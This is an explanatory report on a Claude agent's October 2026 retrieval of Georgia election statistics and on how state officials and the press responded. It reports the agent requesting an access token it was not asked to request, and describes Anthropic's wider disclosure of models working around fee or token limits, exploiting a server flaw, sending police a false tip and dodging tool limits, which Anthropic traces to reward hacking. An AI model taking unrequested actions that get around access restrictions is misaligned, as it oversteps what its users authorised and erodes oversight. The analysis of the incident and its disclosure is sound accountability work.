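# How Georgia officials responded to a Claude agent's retrieval of state election data in October 2026

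## Georgia's election records and who may see them

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic confirmed that its model Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, had retrieved election statistics from a Georgia state website by a method nobody had asked it to use. The news came out on October 25, nine days before the November 3 midterm election. In *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) connected the incident to a series of disclosures by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI about AI systems acting without authorization. In *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, Wickert and Groves (2026) reported that state officials replied that the data was public and there had been no breach.

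Claude was working as an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser or a program to carry out a task in steps, without a person approving each one. To get the figures, it requested an access token, a digital pass that a website issues and then checks before answering a request for data. Some websites give a token to everyone who opens the page, and others only to people who have logged in or paid, so a token alone does not show whether the data is public. Answering that question requires looking at Georgia's election law and the offices that keep the records.

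### Who runs elections in Georgia

Georgia's Secretary of State, who was Brad Raffensperger in October 2026, is the state's chief election official. Under *Section 21-2-50* of the Georgia Code (2024), the Secretary maintains the official list of registered voters, builds the ballots that counties use, trains local officials, receives the counties' returns and totals the votes. The Secretary of State's Office also runs the website where Claude got its figures.

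Counties hold the elections. Each has an election superintendent, a role often filled by a county board. LegalFix's *Section 21-2-70*, a reprint of the statute, lists the superintendent's duties, which include instructing poll officers, inspecting the conduct of elections in each precinct (the local voting district) and certifying the results. County registrars handle the voter rolls, and Rules of the State of Georgia require them to enter new and updated registrations in a timely manner.

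The third body, the State Election Board, has five members and does not keep the voter list or run the website. The board's page *The State Election Board* lists its duties as making rules for uniform election practice, defining what counts as a vote and investigating fraud. Under the statutory text in the Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the board can also authorize the Secretary to investigate, and it reports violations to the Attorney General or a district attorney.

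Relations between the Board and the Secretary are poor. A 2021 law removed Raffensperger as the Board's chair and let the Board seek the removal of county election boards. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the Board took a measured approach at first, but that many of its key relationships broke down later as it kept examining how Fulton County had run the 2020 election. In 2025 the Georgia Supreme Court overrode several of the Board's rules, and by August 2026 the Secretary's staff had stopped attending its meetings. The newspaper also reported that a sizable share of Georgia voters were not confident that the state's elections would be fair and accurate. A headline about an AI system and "voter data" was therefore likely to worry people, whatever the data was.

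### The voter registration system

Georgia restricts access to its voter registration system, the database in which officials create and change voters' records, far more tightly than access to its other election records. The current system, GARViS, went into service in 2023. *Secretary Raffensperger Announces Launch of Georgia Registered Voter Information System* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2023) reported that the system held more than 12 million voter records, 7 million of them for active voters, and over 100 million records of past participation, on servers that met a federal security standard.

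State staff and county registrars work in GARViS. The Georgia Code's *§ 21-2-211* (2026) makes the Secretary responsible for the official list and authorizes the office to supply counties with the equipment to use it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in the system's first year that check-in tablets at polling places also connect to GARViS, while the voting touchscreens and scanners have no internet connection. The state does not sell access to the system. Voters can look up their own voting history back to 1990 on the state's My Voter Page website. The original registration applications are closed to the public unless a court orders otherwise.

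An intruder able to edit this database could delete a registration or change an address, and a voter might then have trouble at check-in. Reading a copy of the data does not allow anyone to make such changes. Both Anthropic and the Secretary's Office told Wickert and Groves that Claude had not entered the system.

### The voter list that Georgia sells

Much of what the state holds on voters is nonetheless for sale. The Georgia Code's *Section 21-2-225* (2024) opens the data on registered voters to public inspection, with a short list of exceptions:

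- the month and day of birth (the year is public)
- Social Security numbers
- driver's license numbers
- email addresses
- the place where a person applied to register
- bank statements that voters submitted under the registration and identification rules

The Secretary must supply copies of the rest and sets the price. Buyers may not use the data for commercial purposes, and Fulton County's *Voter List Order Form* (2023) warns that doing so is a misdemeanor.

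The Georgia Secretary of State's office sells the statewide voter list for $485. A list for a single county costs $70, a congressional district $125, and up to five precincts of a county $35. These prices come from a July 2024 policy, which the office publishes in *Order Voter Registration Lists and Files*. The University of Georgia School of Law's *Guide to Accessing Election Records in Georgia* still lists an older price of $250 for the statewide list. Anyone can order with a credit card, and the file arrives by email after about two weeks. The office accepts no custom orders, and its price list includes only lists of voters, not tables of totals.

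The file a buyer receives has 52 fields, including the voter's full name, registration number, home and mailing addresses, year of birth, race, gender and registration date, along with the districts the voter lives in, from Congress down to the fire district. Two fields concern voting: the date the person last voted and the party whose primary ballot they last took. Voters under a protective or restraining order, or living in a family violence shelter, can join a program called VoteSafe, which the Georgia Department of Driver Services says keeps their home address from public disclosure.

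The list records only the most recent vote, as the Georgia Secretary of State's office states on its order form, *Voters List Order* (2022). For earlier elections, the office posts separate voter history files on its website that show who took part in each one.

### Where the state draws the line

In 2025 the US Department of Justice asked Georgia for the confidential fields as well, arguing that it needed unredacted voter rolls to check that states were maintaining them as federal law requires. The state's general counsel, McGowan (2025), answered in *Request for Information under the National Voter Registration Act*, a letter of December 8. She sent the complete list of registered voters, including the date each had last voted, but left out full birth dates, Social Security numbers and driver's license numbers. She also pointed the department to the voter history files and the state's online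 statistics.

Section 21-2-225 does allow the state to give those three items to a federal agency, if the agency has authority to keep them and uses them only to identify voters in its own database. McGowan replied that the department had not made its request on that basis.

The department sued. On January 13, 2026, a state Senate resolution called on the office to hand over the numbers, and the office refused the same day. In its statement, *Secretary Raffensperger Continues Fight to Keep Georgians' Social Security Numbers* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026), the office accused the department of planning to share the data with an unnamed third party outside government. A spokesperson said that if senators wanted the data released, "they need to change the law they wrote and passed."

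A federal judge in Macon dismissed the suit that month because the department had filed it in the wrong court. The department refiled, and Judge Victoria Marie Calvert dismissed that case too on September 30, 2026. Groves (2026) reported in *Judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit seeking Georgia voter data* that Calvert found federal law neither requires Georgia to disclose the sensitive fields nor overrides the state's privacy law. Georgia could meet its federal duties with a redacted list, according to WSB-TV's *Federal judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit seeking Georgia’s unredacted voter records* (2026).

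The state gave the federal government roughly what anyone can buy for $485, and went to court over the rest. Less than four weeks after that ruling, the same office was answering questions about Claude.

### Aggregate counts

Anthropic described the figures that Claude retrieved as aggregate counts, which are totals for a group, such as the number of voters in a county, with no names attached. Georgia publishes many such totals on its Election Data Hub, the public section of the Secretary of State's website for election and voter statistics. EconoTimes' *Claude’s Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026) noted that the hub has downloadable statistics on active and inactive voters and an interactive turnout map. Since April 2026, visitors have been able to filter the map by Republican, Democratic or nonpartisan ballot. In the Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary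 Raffensperger Unveils New Voter Data Tool to Enhance Election Transparency* (2026), Raffensperger promoted this feature as a way to build public trust.

The Secretary's Office calls the hub free and public, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). WSB-TV's *AI bot accessed public voter data through Georgia data hub, state says* (2026) describes it as a place where "people and systems" can get information, which would include automated programs.

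The Georgia Code's *§ 21-2-421* (2026) requires each county to report to the Secretary, by 11:59 p.m. on election day, how many ballots were cast, and to post that number in a prominent public place. Catoosa County's *OCGA 21-2-421 Required Reporting After Closing of Polls* (2026), posted after the primary of May 19, 2026, lists 197 absentee ballots that arrived by mail before the deadline.

The hub's turnout counts come from lists of individual people. According to a 2022 version of the Georgia Secretary of State's page, these lists were the absentee voter files and voter history files on the same website. In the days after an election, counties upload the record of who voted, and software adds up the entries.

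An invented precinct with six registered voters makes the step from list to count easier to see. Someone who bought its voter list at the end of May 2026 might find these entries, with most of the fields left out:

| Name | Birth year | Street | Last vote date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Adams | 1951 | Oak Street | May 19, 2026 |
| Ben Baker | 1968 | Oak Street | November 5, 2024 |
| Carla Cruz | 1979 | Elm Street | May 19, 2026 |
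| Dan Dixon | 1984 | Elm Street | May 19, 2026 |
| Eve Ellis | 1990 | Pine Street | November 8, 2022 |
| Frank Ford | 2004 | Pine Street | May 19, 2026 |

Four of the six voted in the May primary, a turnout of 67 percent. Anyone with the list can see that Adams voted and Baker did not, but the aggregate count of four out of six doesn't identify any voter. Neither the list nor the count shows whom Adams voted for, because officials do not enter that choice in a voter's record.

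The list also becomes less accurate for counting voters in past elections. If Adams votes again in November, her last vote date changes, and a list bought after that would show only three voters for the May primary. A researcher would need the voter history file for the primary to get the right count.

A turnout count for a group of one reveals whether that person voted. Ford is the precinct's only voter born after 2000, so anyone who knows him could learn from a count of "one of one" for that age group that he voted. A count of "six of six" for the whole precinct would show that all its voters had voted. The harm is small in Georgia because the state already makes public whether a named person voted, but finer breakdowns produce groups of one more often.

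### Vote tallies

A vote tally is the number of votes each candidate received. Tallies come from counted ballots and turnout figures come from lists of voters, but everyday language often doesn't distinguish them. Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Claude had accessed "aggregate vote counts", which could mean either.

Georgia's vote tallies are public and free. Under the Georgia Code's *§ 21-2-420* (2026), poll officials post each precinct's results on the precinct door after the polls close. The county superintendent then certifies and posts the county's results, and the Secretary computes the state totals. Counties also put their reports online. The Georgia State Election Board's *News & Announcements* page links to a library of scanned ballots from elections since the 2024 presidential primary.

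A group of one is more serious here because Georgia's constitution guarantees a secret ballot. If Ford had been the only person to vote in his precinct, the sheet on the door would show his choices. Scanned ballots could also reveal votes, because anyone who could match the order of the images to the order in which people voted could work out who cast which ballot. The Georgia State Election Board's *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy* (2026), scheduled for possible adoption on August 19, 2026, would require the Secretary to update the voting software so that the identifying numbers on ballot images are properly random.

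## The retrieval, Anthropic's report and the private notices, up to October 24

### What Claude did

A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5, a model the company released in June 2026, on a statistics project that needed public data from a government agency's website. The website offered the data through a dashboard, a page where visitors look up numbers from a database. An Anthropic spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that Claude requested a token to query the dashboard "without being asked to". The spokesperson also called the information "normally available for a fee", which seems inconsistent with the state's description of its data hub as free.

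Collecting data from the agency's website was therefore part of the job, and Claude did not seek out Georgia's election data on its own initiative. However, nobody had asked it to make the token request.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) relayed a little more detail from the Guardian. According to Anthropic, the model found a loophole in an old version of the agency's website, which issued tokens to visitors. Claude asked for a token, received one and could then reach the data. The account mentions no stolen password or false identity. It leaves open whether the agency meant the tokens for every visitor or only for people who had paid, although the word "loophole" suggests that Anthropic did not think the agency had intended this route.

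Curi and Isenstadt also wrote, in their own words, that the retrieval took place in a "training run". That conflicts with the spokesperson's statement to them that the company was using the model internally for a project. In a training run, software automatically sets a model tasks and adjusts the model according to how well it does, whereas in internal use an employee gives the model real work and wants the results. The spokesperson's version has more support, because Anthropic's October 9 report also describes a case of this kind as happening during internal use.

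Wickert and Groves noted in late October that officials had not said when the retrieval happened, and no date has come out since. It happened no later than October 8, when Anthropic told the state. It could have happened before Mythos 5 was released in June, because Anthropic was already running the model before then. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) listed Mythos 5 among the models that had gained access to outside computer systems in tests before their release. A researcher could also have used it in the spring, so the state may have learned of the retrieval within days or only after several months.

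### The report of October 9

The case first became public in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which did not name Georgia. The report came out of a search that Anthropic began in July of past transcripts, the written records of what its models do. Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), describes the order of the search. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, then at tests where it had deliberately allowed one. It found nothing else as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed in July, and widened the search to milder cases. By October it was also checking records of its own staff's use of Claude.

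Anthropic sorted what it found into four categories of behavior:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have done so
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to open web pages

The Georgia retrieval fits the category of data behind a token or a fee. Wickert and Groves wrote only that Anthropic "appeared to reference" Georgia in the report, but one case in the report closely matches it. The report describes a researcher using Mythos 5 on a statistics project that drew public data from an agency's website, and the spokesperson later described the Georgia case in nearly the same terms. The category also includes a separate case from a test, in which Mythos 5 used a token to reach data on a local government's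 map website.

In other cases, Claude ran calculations on a university's server and sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Several models also shortened web addresses to get past a length limit.

Anthropic said it did not name the organizations because doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to. For the same reasons, it gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It disclosed that some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

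These reasons do not apply equally to Georgia. An agency with an unrepaired flaw has good cause to keep its name out of the news, but the Secretary of State's Office later said it saw no reason to change its website. The remaining reason is that organizations asked for anonymity, but Anthropic wrote about them as a group, so its statement does not establish that Georgia did.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. For Georgia, that judgment depends on the kind of data involved. If Claude took only aggregate counts, no voter lost any privacy and no record changed, and the state agrees with the company on both points. But behavior with little impact can still be serious, because a model that works around a restriction to get harmless figures might do the same to get sensitive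 ones, and it is partly luck that the first result was harmless. Anthropic published the cases and restricted its own testing because of them, which suggests that it saw the behavior as a problem even where the consequences were slight.

### Anthropic's explanation and its new restrictions

Anthropic calls the main cause "persistence". When Claude cannot finish a task within its instructions, it sometimes looks for a workaround instead of stopping to report the problem. According to Park, the company traces this partly to reward hacking, a known problem in training. AI models learn many skills by trial and error, with software rewarding successful attempts. If the software rewards an attempt that succeeded through a loophole, the model learns that loopholes work and may look for them elsewhere. Anthropic tries to filter such cases out of training, but the training environments are imperfect.

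Vague instructions also contributed. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had specified which websites Claude could use and what it could do there. For example, anyone may have Georgia's election statistics, so a person could reasonably read a request for "public data" as covering any public figures the website would return. Another person would stop at the mention of a fee and ask the researcher. Anthropic believes better instructions alone cannot solve the problem, because users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

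"Persistence" describes a model that meets a restriction and goes around it. It explains the Georgia case well if the old website reserved the dashboard for paying customers. If the website gave a token to every visitor, Claude may have met no real restriction, and requesting the token was close to what an ordinary browser does when it loads a page.

Anthropic's most visible remedy was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs to measure what its models can do and how they behave. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's condition for restoring access, that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Tests of web research are hard to imitate offline, and without live access Anthropic's results are difficult to compare with those of other companies,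 which run the same tests on the live internet.

The restriction makes sense because most of the cases came from testing. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behavior turns up. But the restriction would not have prevented the Georgia retrieval, because the researcher was using Claude for a project, not testing it. For that kind of use, Anthropic relies on further training and on classifiers, programs that screen a model's actions and flag or block suspicious ones. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, noted that the company had admitted its training for good behavior is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. The spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that Anthropic had "since put in place mitigations to block these kinds of actions" but did not describe them,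 so outsiders have little basis for judging whether a similar request would fail today.

### The private notices

The Secretary of State's Office told WSB-TV that Anthropic first contacted it on October 8 (*Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive voter information*, 2026). The White House alerted the office on October 9, the same day Anthropic published its report, so Georgia had at most about a day's warning before the case became public in anonymous form. The office was already at odds with the administration, which on September 30 had lost its lawsuit over Georgia's confidential voter data.

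For the next two weeks, the three parties that knew of Georgia's involvement did not disclose it publicly. Anthropic had already published its report without naming the state, and the Secretary's Office made no announcement. The White House, which knew of the case from Anthropic's briefing, did not name the state either. Press coverage of the report focused on the false police tip and the internet cutoff. Sizov's October 11 article mentioned that Claude had reached databases without paying fees, but did not indicate that an election office was involved.

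By then, Anthropic usually contacted affected organizations privately. When it disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, it contacted them but did not publish their names, according to Axios. This practice lets the organization decide whether to make the incident public. That is considerate toward a business whose security has failed, but less clearly right for a public agency, because voters might want to know what happened on its website even if the agency does not want to tell them.

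### What Congress had asked about telling affected parties

Members of Congress had raised the subject of notices two months before Georgia received one. On August 10 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter to Anthropic about the break-ins disclosed in July. The company replied on August 24, and in a second letter on September 2 Casar (2026) told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the reply was insufficient and asked for full answers by September 15.

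Two of the unanswered questions are relevant to Georgia. Casar had asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container, the closed-off computing environment where it is supposed to run, and whether Anthropic had told the affected party, any government body or the public. He had also asked when the company's internal rules require it to report an incident to the people affected and to the government.

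Even a full answer to the question about containers might not have covered the Georgia retrieval, because the researcher's task called for Claude to use a public website and Claude did not need to break out of anything. The question about reporting rules applies directly. The October 9 report partly addressed it by confirming that Anthropic had notified each agency, but Casar wanted to know what the company is obliged to do, and how quickly.

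Anthropic was slow to detect the July incidents. Casar pointed out that the earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He found nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is also unclear how quickly Anthropic acted in the Georgia case, because the date of the retrieval is missing. The October 8 notice would be prompt if the retrieval took place in late September, but slow if it took place in June.

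### Georgia's breach notification law

Georgia's data breach law, the Georgia Personal Identity Protection Act, covers many state and local agencies as well as companies that trade in personal data. If someone acquires personal information from one of these bodies without authorization and compromises the information's security, the body must tell the affected residents without unreasonable delay.

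The Act defines personal information narrowly, as a person's name together with an item such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number or password that would open an account. Those items also count without the name if they are enough for identity theft. The definition excludes information that is lawfully available to the general public from government records.

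Aggregate counts, even a turnout count for a group of one, do not meet this definition because they contain no names, account details or other items on the list. The voter list that Georgia sells names millions of people, but it would also fall outside the definition because it omits Social Security and driver's license numbers.

If an agent had entered the voter registration system and copied those numbers, the Secretary's Office would probably have had to notify the voters concerned, and silence until after an election would have been hard to defend. As both Anthropic and the state describe the retrieval, the Act did not require the office to tell anyone. That supports the later statement by the office's spokesperson, Robert Sinners, that there was "no data breach", at least as Georgia law defines the term.

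The Act's purpose, however, is to protect people from identity theft, not to keep voters informed about the office that runs their elections. It also places its duty on the body that holds the data, so Anthropic had no obligation under the Act to report its model's actions to Georgia.

### The dispute over late disclosure

Curi and Isenstadt reported that administration officials had urged the Secretary's Office to disclose the matter publicly sooner, and that the office did not act on the requests. They cited one unnamed source, described as "familiar", and printed no response from the state. They presented the administration as having shifted its criticism to Georgia after earlier faulting Anthropic for inadequate disclosure of AI incidents.

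The claim is plausible, since the state confirms that the White House alerted it on October 9. But the request to go public, its date and its wording all depend on the one source. The administration had just lost in court to the same office, and Anthropic had reason to welcome a story in which someone else was slow to disclose. A connection to either could have biased the source's account, and readers cannot tell whether the source had one.

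Raffensperger did not directly answer the charge of delay. He came closest on October 26, when he told WSB-TV that his office had done its "due diligence" and suggested that some people had thought "there's nothing there, because it was publicly available". His remarks imply that the office stayed silent because it had looked into the matter and found nothing worth announcing. He neither confirmed nor denied that federal officials had pressed him to speak.

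There is a reasonable case for that choice. Voters did not need to do anything to protect themselves, and the law did not require notice. An office that announces an AI incident before it has finished checking may have to correct itself, and a correction during an election campaign could do more damage than the original news. Any announcement that mentioned "AI" and "voter data" also risked frightening people, even though the data was only a set of totals.

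Most of these reasons are weaker once the checks are complete. WSB-TV reported that the office's investigation and a later one by Anthropic both found that Claude had no access to sensitive information, but it did not date either finding. The office's silence was ordinary caution if it was still investigating in the third week of October. But if it had its answer within a few days of October 8, it could have published a short statement then with the same reassurances it gave after the story broke, and voters would have had more time to absorb them before November 3.

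The secret was also unlikely to last. Anthropic had already said publicly that its models had worked around restrictions on state government websites, and people at the company, in the White House and in the Secretary's Office knew which state was involved. Philadelphia's police department offers an example of early confirmation. By October 11 it had acknowledged that the false homicide tip came through its form, explained that the form's spam filter had caught the tip and that no investigator received it, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny included the department's explanation and complaint alongside Anthropic's account.

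Georgia's office had equally reassuring facts and a stronger reason to present them itself, because many Georgians already distrusted the state's elections. It had no legal duty to do so, and waiting a few days would have been sensible. But it waited more than two weeks, so the first public account of the incident described a bypassed paywall and disclosure requests that had been ignored.

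## What Georgia officials and others said on October 25 and 26

### Sunday, October 25

Jordan Fuchs, Georgia's deputy secretary of state, was the first official to comment publicly. "This was publicly available data accessed through our data hub," she told WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, which published her comment at 4:12 pm on Sunday, October 25. She added that Claude had not entered the voter registration system. State officials also said Claude had not accessed a voter file, which would list individual voters. According to Tech Times, Fuchs gave CBS News Atlanta the same comment.

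WSB-TV noted that the state had not specified which public data Claude accessed. Fuchs's quoted comment also did not mention that Claude had acted without being asked, or that Anthropic had told the office on October 8. A viewer could easily have assumed that the office had just found out, when it had known for 17 days. The station did not report the date of the notice until Monday evening.

Compton (2026) gave a similar account in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, published on the Fox Business website at 5:32 pm. She also reported that officials had ruled out access to voter files and the registration system. Fox Business updated the page at 8:00 pm, so some of the wording may date from then.

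The Axios report by Curi and Isenstadt appeared at 6:26 pm, a little over two hours after Fuchs's comment, and gave a different account. According to its headline, Claude had "bypassed a paywall" to get voter data "without authorization". The reporters attributed the paywall claim to both Georgia officials and Anthropic but quoted no one using the word "paywall". The Anthropic spokesperson they quoted mentioned a token and a fee.

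Fuchs spoke before Axios published its report, so she was not responding to its headline. She may have known the report was coming, since reporters usually ask for comment before publishing and Curi and Isenstadt cited Georgia officials. If so, talking to a local station first meant that many Georgians would hear "publicly available" before "paywall". This is a guess, because WSB-TV did not explain what prompted her to speak.

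### Monday, October 26

Raffensperger's first published remarks that day were about the last week of early voting, not the data retrieval. The Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB carried his interview at 7:53 am in *Georgia election officials confirm AI bot accessed public voting data* (2026). He said the state would hold a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the election, covering all 14 congressional races and six statewide ones. These audits check a random sample of paper ballots large enough to give strong evidence that the reported winner won. "We built a system that people can verify," he said. He also pointed to photo ID, citizenship checks and an outside audit that had found the voter list 99.9 percent accurate.

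Raffensperger told the station, "We're going to beat this thing to death with audits." He was almost certainly talking about the election results, because a ballot audit cannot check what a program did on a statistics website. The station introduced the remark with the words "Despite the incident", so a listener could think "this thing" meant the Claude retrieval. None of his quoted words in the interview mention Claude.

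In the same story, 95.5 WSB reported, citing the Secretary of State's Office, that Claude had reached the data through the hub by "bypassing a paywall". The office was denying this by the end of the day. Someone in the office may have accepted that description at first, or the station may have taken the attribution from Axios, which had published the evening before. The second explanation seems more likely, because Fuchs had already called the data public and the station did not quote an official on the point. But it would not explain why Curi and Isenstadt had attributed the claim to Georgia officials.

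Robert Sinners, a spokesperson for the office, gave the broadest denial, in a Monday story by Wickert and Groves of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that has no timestamp. Sinners said the agent had "accessed publicly available voter information, just as anyone else in this country can". He said there had been "no data breach, hack or unlawful or harmful tampering" involving voter information or election systems, and that the office had "zero reason to make any changes to our public facing website".

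The office also published a written statement on Monday. Tech Times reported on it early on Tuesday and quoted Raffensperger's reply to suggestions of a security breach. "Accessing public information is not a hack," he said, "and pretending otherwise is reckless and dangerous." He did not say whom he was accusing. The words "paywall" and "authorization" in the Axios article had alarmed people, but the article does not contain the word "hack".

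The office said Anthropic had confirmed that its agent did not bypass a paywall and had used information available through the public hub. Axios and the Journal-Constitution quoted Anthropic's spokesperson, but the quotes did not include this confirmation. Whether the state or Axios was right about the paywall depends on which data Claude retrieved and what the website normally charged for it.

Raffensperger also spoke to reporters on Monday. WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access* (2026), published at 6:15 pm, has his fullest spoken comments. He began by referring to Anthropic's account, "what they said in their report", and repeated that the information was publicly available. He then defended his office's handling of the matter and said, "No personalized information was put out there, so elections are secure ..."

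Raffensperger had good reason to believe both claims in that sentence, but the "so" between them is wrong because the absence of a privacy leak does not prove that elections are secure. Keeping personal information private protects voters from identity theft and harassment. A secure election also needs accurate voter rolls and correctly counted ballots. An intruder could expose personal information without altering the rolls or the count, or do the reverse.

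Governor Brian Kemp, who had been secretary of state for eight years, gave a different reason for confidence, stressing that voting equipment is offline. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026) reported this at 5:32 pm on Monday, and 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp reassures Georgia voters after AI bot accesses public election data* (2026) carried a longer version of his comments the next morning. Kemp said the subject was "on top of mind for everybody", referred reporters "back to the secretary on the details" and said he was "still very confident in our elections process". He said it was good for people to know that the voting machines "are not hooked up to the internet" and that officials check them publicly and seal them before the election.

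Kemp's argument that the voting machines were offline would hold even if Claude had copied confidential records. But he was responding to a worry about voting machines, and neither Anthropic nor Axios had suggested that Claude had any contact with one. He left the questions about the website to Raffensperger.

### Where the state and Anthropic agreed

Officials and the company agreed on what Claude had left alone, but several of the more reassuring claims came only from the state. Reports often described the two as saying the same thing. The table compares the public statements of October 25 and 26.

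| Claim | Georgia officials | Anthropic's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| The data was public | Fuchs, Sinners and Raffensperger | Agreed, but said the information was normally available for a fee |
| Claude did not enter the voter registration system | Fuchs and the Secretary's Office | Agreed |
| Claude obtained no individual voter records | The Secretary's Office | Agreed |
| Claude changed no records | The Secretary's Office | Agreed |
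| There was no hack or data breach | Sinners; Raffensperger on "hack" | Made no such statement |
| There was no unlawful tampering | Sinners | Made no such statement |
| Claude did not bypass a paywall | The written statement, citing Anthropic | Made no such statement |
| Elections are secure | Raffensperger and Kemp | Made no such statement |

The spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that Claude had taken "only aggregate counts", which anyone could derive "from voter data the state makes available to anyone for a fee". This does not establish the state's broader claim that the data was public, by which it meant that the totals themselves were free on the website.

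The agreement about the voter registration system is stronger evidence because the state and Anthropic had different ways of checking. A website's owner can look at its records of incoming requests, and Anthropic can read the transcript of what Claude did. Both investigated and found no access to sensitive information, but their accounts were not fully independent. Raffensperger referred reporters to Anthropic's report, and his office cited Anthropic on the paywall, so on those points the state was partly repeating what Anthropic had told it.

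Anthropic made no claim about the security of Georgia's elections, which is unsurprising because it doesn't run them and can't vouch for them. Its lack of comment on the law is harder to interpret. A company whose product acted without permission has an interest in saying the action was lawful, but also a reason to leave legal conclusions to lawyers.

In Sinners's statement, "unlawful" describes tampering with voter information or election systems, though readers could easily take him to mean that no law had been broken. His denial does not strictly cover the way Claude got the figures, because a program can retrieve data by a forbidden route without tampering with anything. His comparison with "anyone else in this country" does imply that the retrieval was lawful, since the public is free to use the hub. But Sinners was a spokesperson describing an incident on his own office's website, and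 prosecutors and the courts would have to decide whether anyone had broken a law.

Sinners saw no reason to change the website, while Anthropic had already added measures to block this kind of action. These positions are compatible because the office was judging whether its data had been harmed, while Anthropic was judging whether its model had behaved as it should.

### The phrase "no foul play"

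The phrase "officials say there was no foul play" comes from the headline of *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026), which Scripps News, a national news network, published at 7:48 pm on Monday. The officials quoted by WSB-TV, 95.5 WSB, the Journal-Constitution and Tech Times did not use the words "no foul play". The closest match is Sinners's denial of "unlawful or harmful tampering", which the headline may summarize.

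The headline is broader than Sinners's denial, which was about harm to voter information and election systems. "Foul play" usually suggests a crime or a deliberate dirty trick, so ruling it out sounds like clearing everyone involved, including Claude and Anthropic. But Anthropic thought its model had done something it should not have done. The phrase fairly describes the state's general attitude, but it should not be quoted as an official's words.

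### How news outlets framed the story

Local broadcasters mostly led with the state's point that the data was public. WSB-TV's first headline used the words "public voter data" and named the state as its source, and both of 95.5 WSB's headlines described the data as public. 95.5 WSB's Tuesday story about Kemp no longer mentioned a paywall. Wickert and Groves' headline in the Journal-Constitution left out "public", but the line beneath it cited both Anthropic and the Secretary of State as saying that Claude had accessed no individual voting records.

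Axios set the headline about bypassing a paywall to appear when people shared its report on social media. The page itself had a milder headline, "Anthropic model accessed voter information". People who saw only the shared link got the story's most disputed claim without the spokesperson's quotes that would have helped them judge it.

The paywall claim also changed as other outlets repeated it. The spokesperson had described a request for a token and information that normally cost money. Curi and Isenstadt summarized this as bypassing a paywall and attributed the summary to both Georgia officials and the company. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, in India's Free Press Journal, attributed it to Anthropic alone. Tech Times reported the state's objection but attributed the Axios claim only to Anthropic, without mentioning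 that Axios had also cited Georgia officials.

Outlets also used different terms for the data. Scripps News and Fox Business wrote "voter data", which could suggest names and addresses. The Journal-Constitution's "voting data" is vaguer, and the Free Press Journal's "vote-count data" sounds like election results. Anthropic's own term, "aggregate counts", is more accurate than any of these but would mean little to most people in a headline. People who read only the headlines could have thought that an AI system had accessed their personal details or the results of an election.

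### Other responses

The White House's criticism of the state became public through the unnamed source whom Curi and Isenstadt cited on the delay in disclosure, and their report quotes no White House official by name. Neither their report nor the stories by Wickert and Groves and by 95.5 WSB quote anyone from the State Election Board, a county election office, Georgia's congressional delegation, a campaign or a voting rights group.

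Part of the explanation is that the incident had been public for about a day when most of this coverage appeared. The State Election Board was still an obvious place to ask for comment, given its poor relations with Raffensperger's office. County officials, who were running the last week of early voting, could have said whether voters were asking about the news.

Reporters looked for some views from outside the government. WSB-TV interviewed Andy Green, a cybersecurity professor at Kennesaw State University, who agreed with the investigations' findings. Wickert and Groves mentioned a new Journal-Constitution poll in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported more regulation of AI. The poll measured opinion about AI in general, not how Georgians reacted to this incident or whether they believed the state's reassurances.

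## Which data Claude retrieved, and whether it avoided a fee

### Counts of voters or counts of votes

Neither Anthropic nor the state has said publicly which dataset Claude queried. EconoTimes looked at the hub's page on the evening the news broke and found nothing that tied the incident to a particular table. No official or news outlet appears to have named one since. The only evidence is people's descriptions of the data, which differ.

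Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Claude had accessed "aggregate vote counts". Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), published about twenty minutes later, uses "vote count data" in its headline but "aggregate voter counts" in its text. Unlike a count of voters, a count of votes could be an election result.

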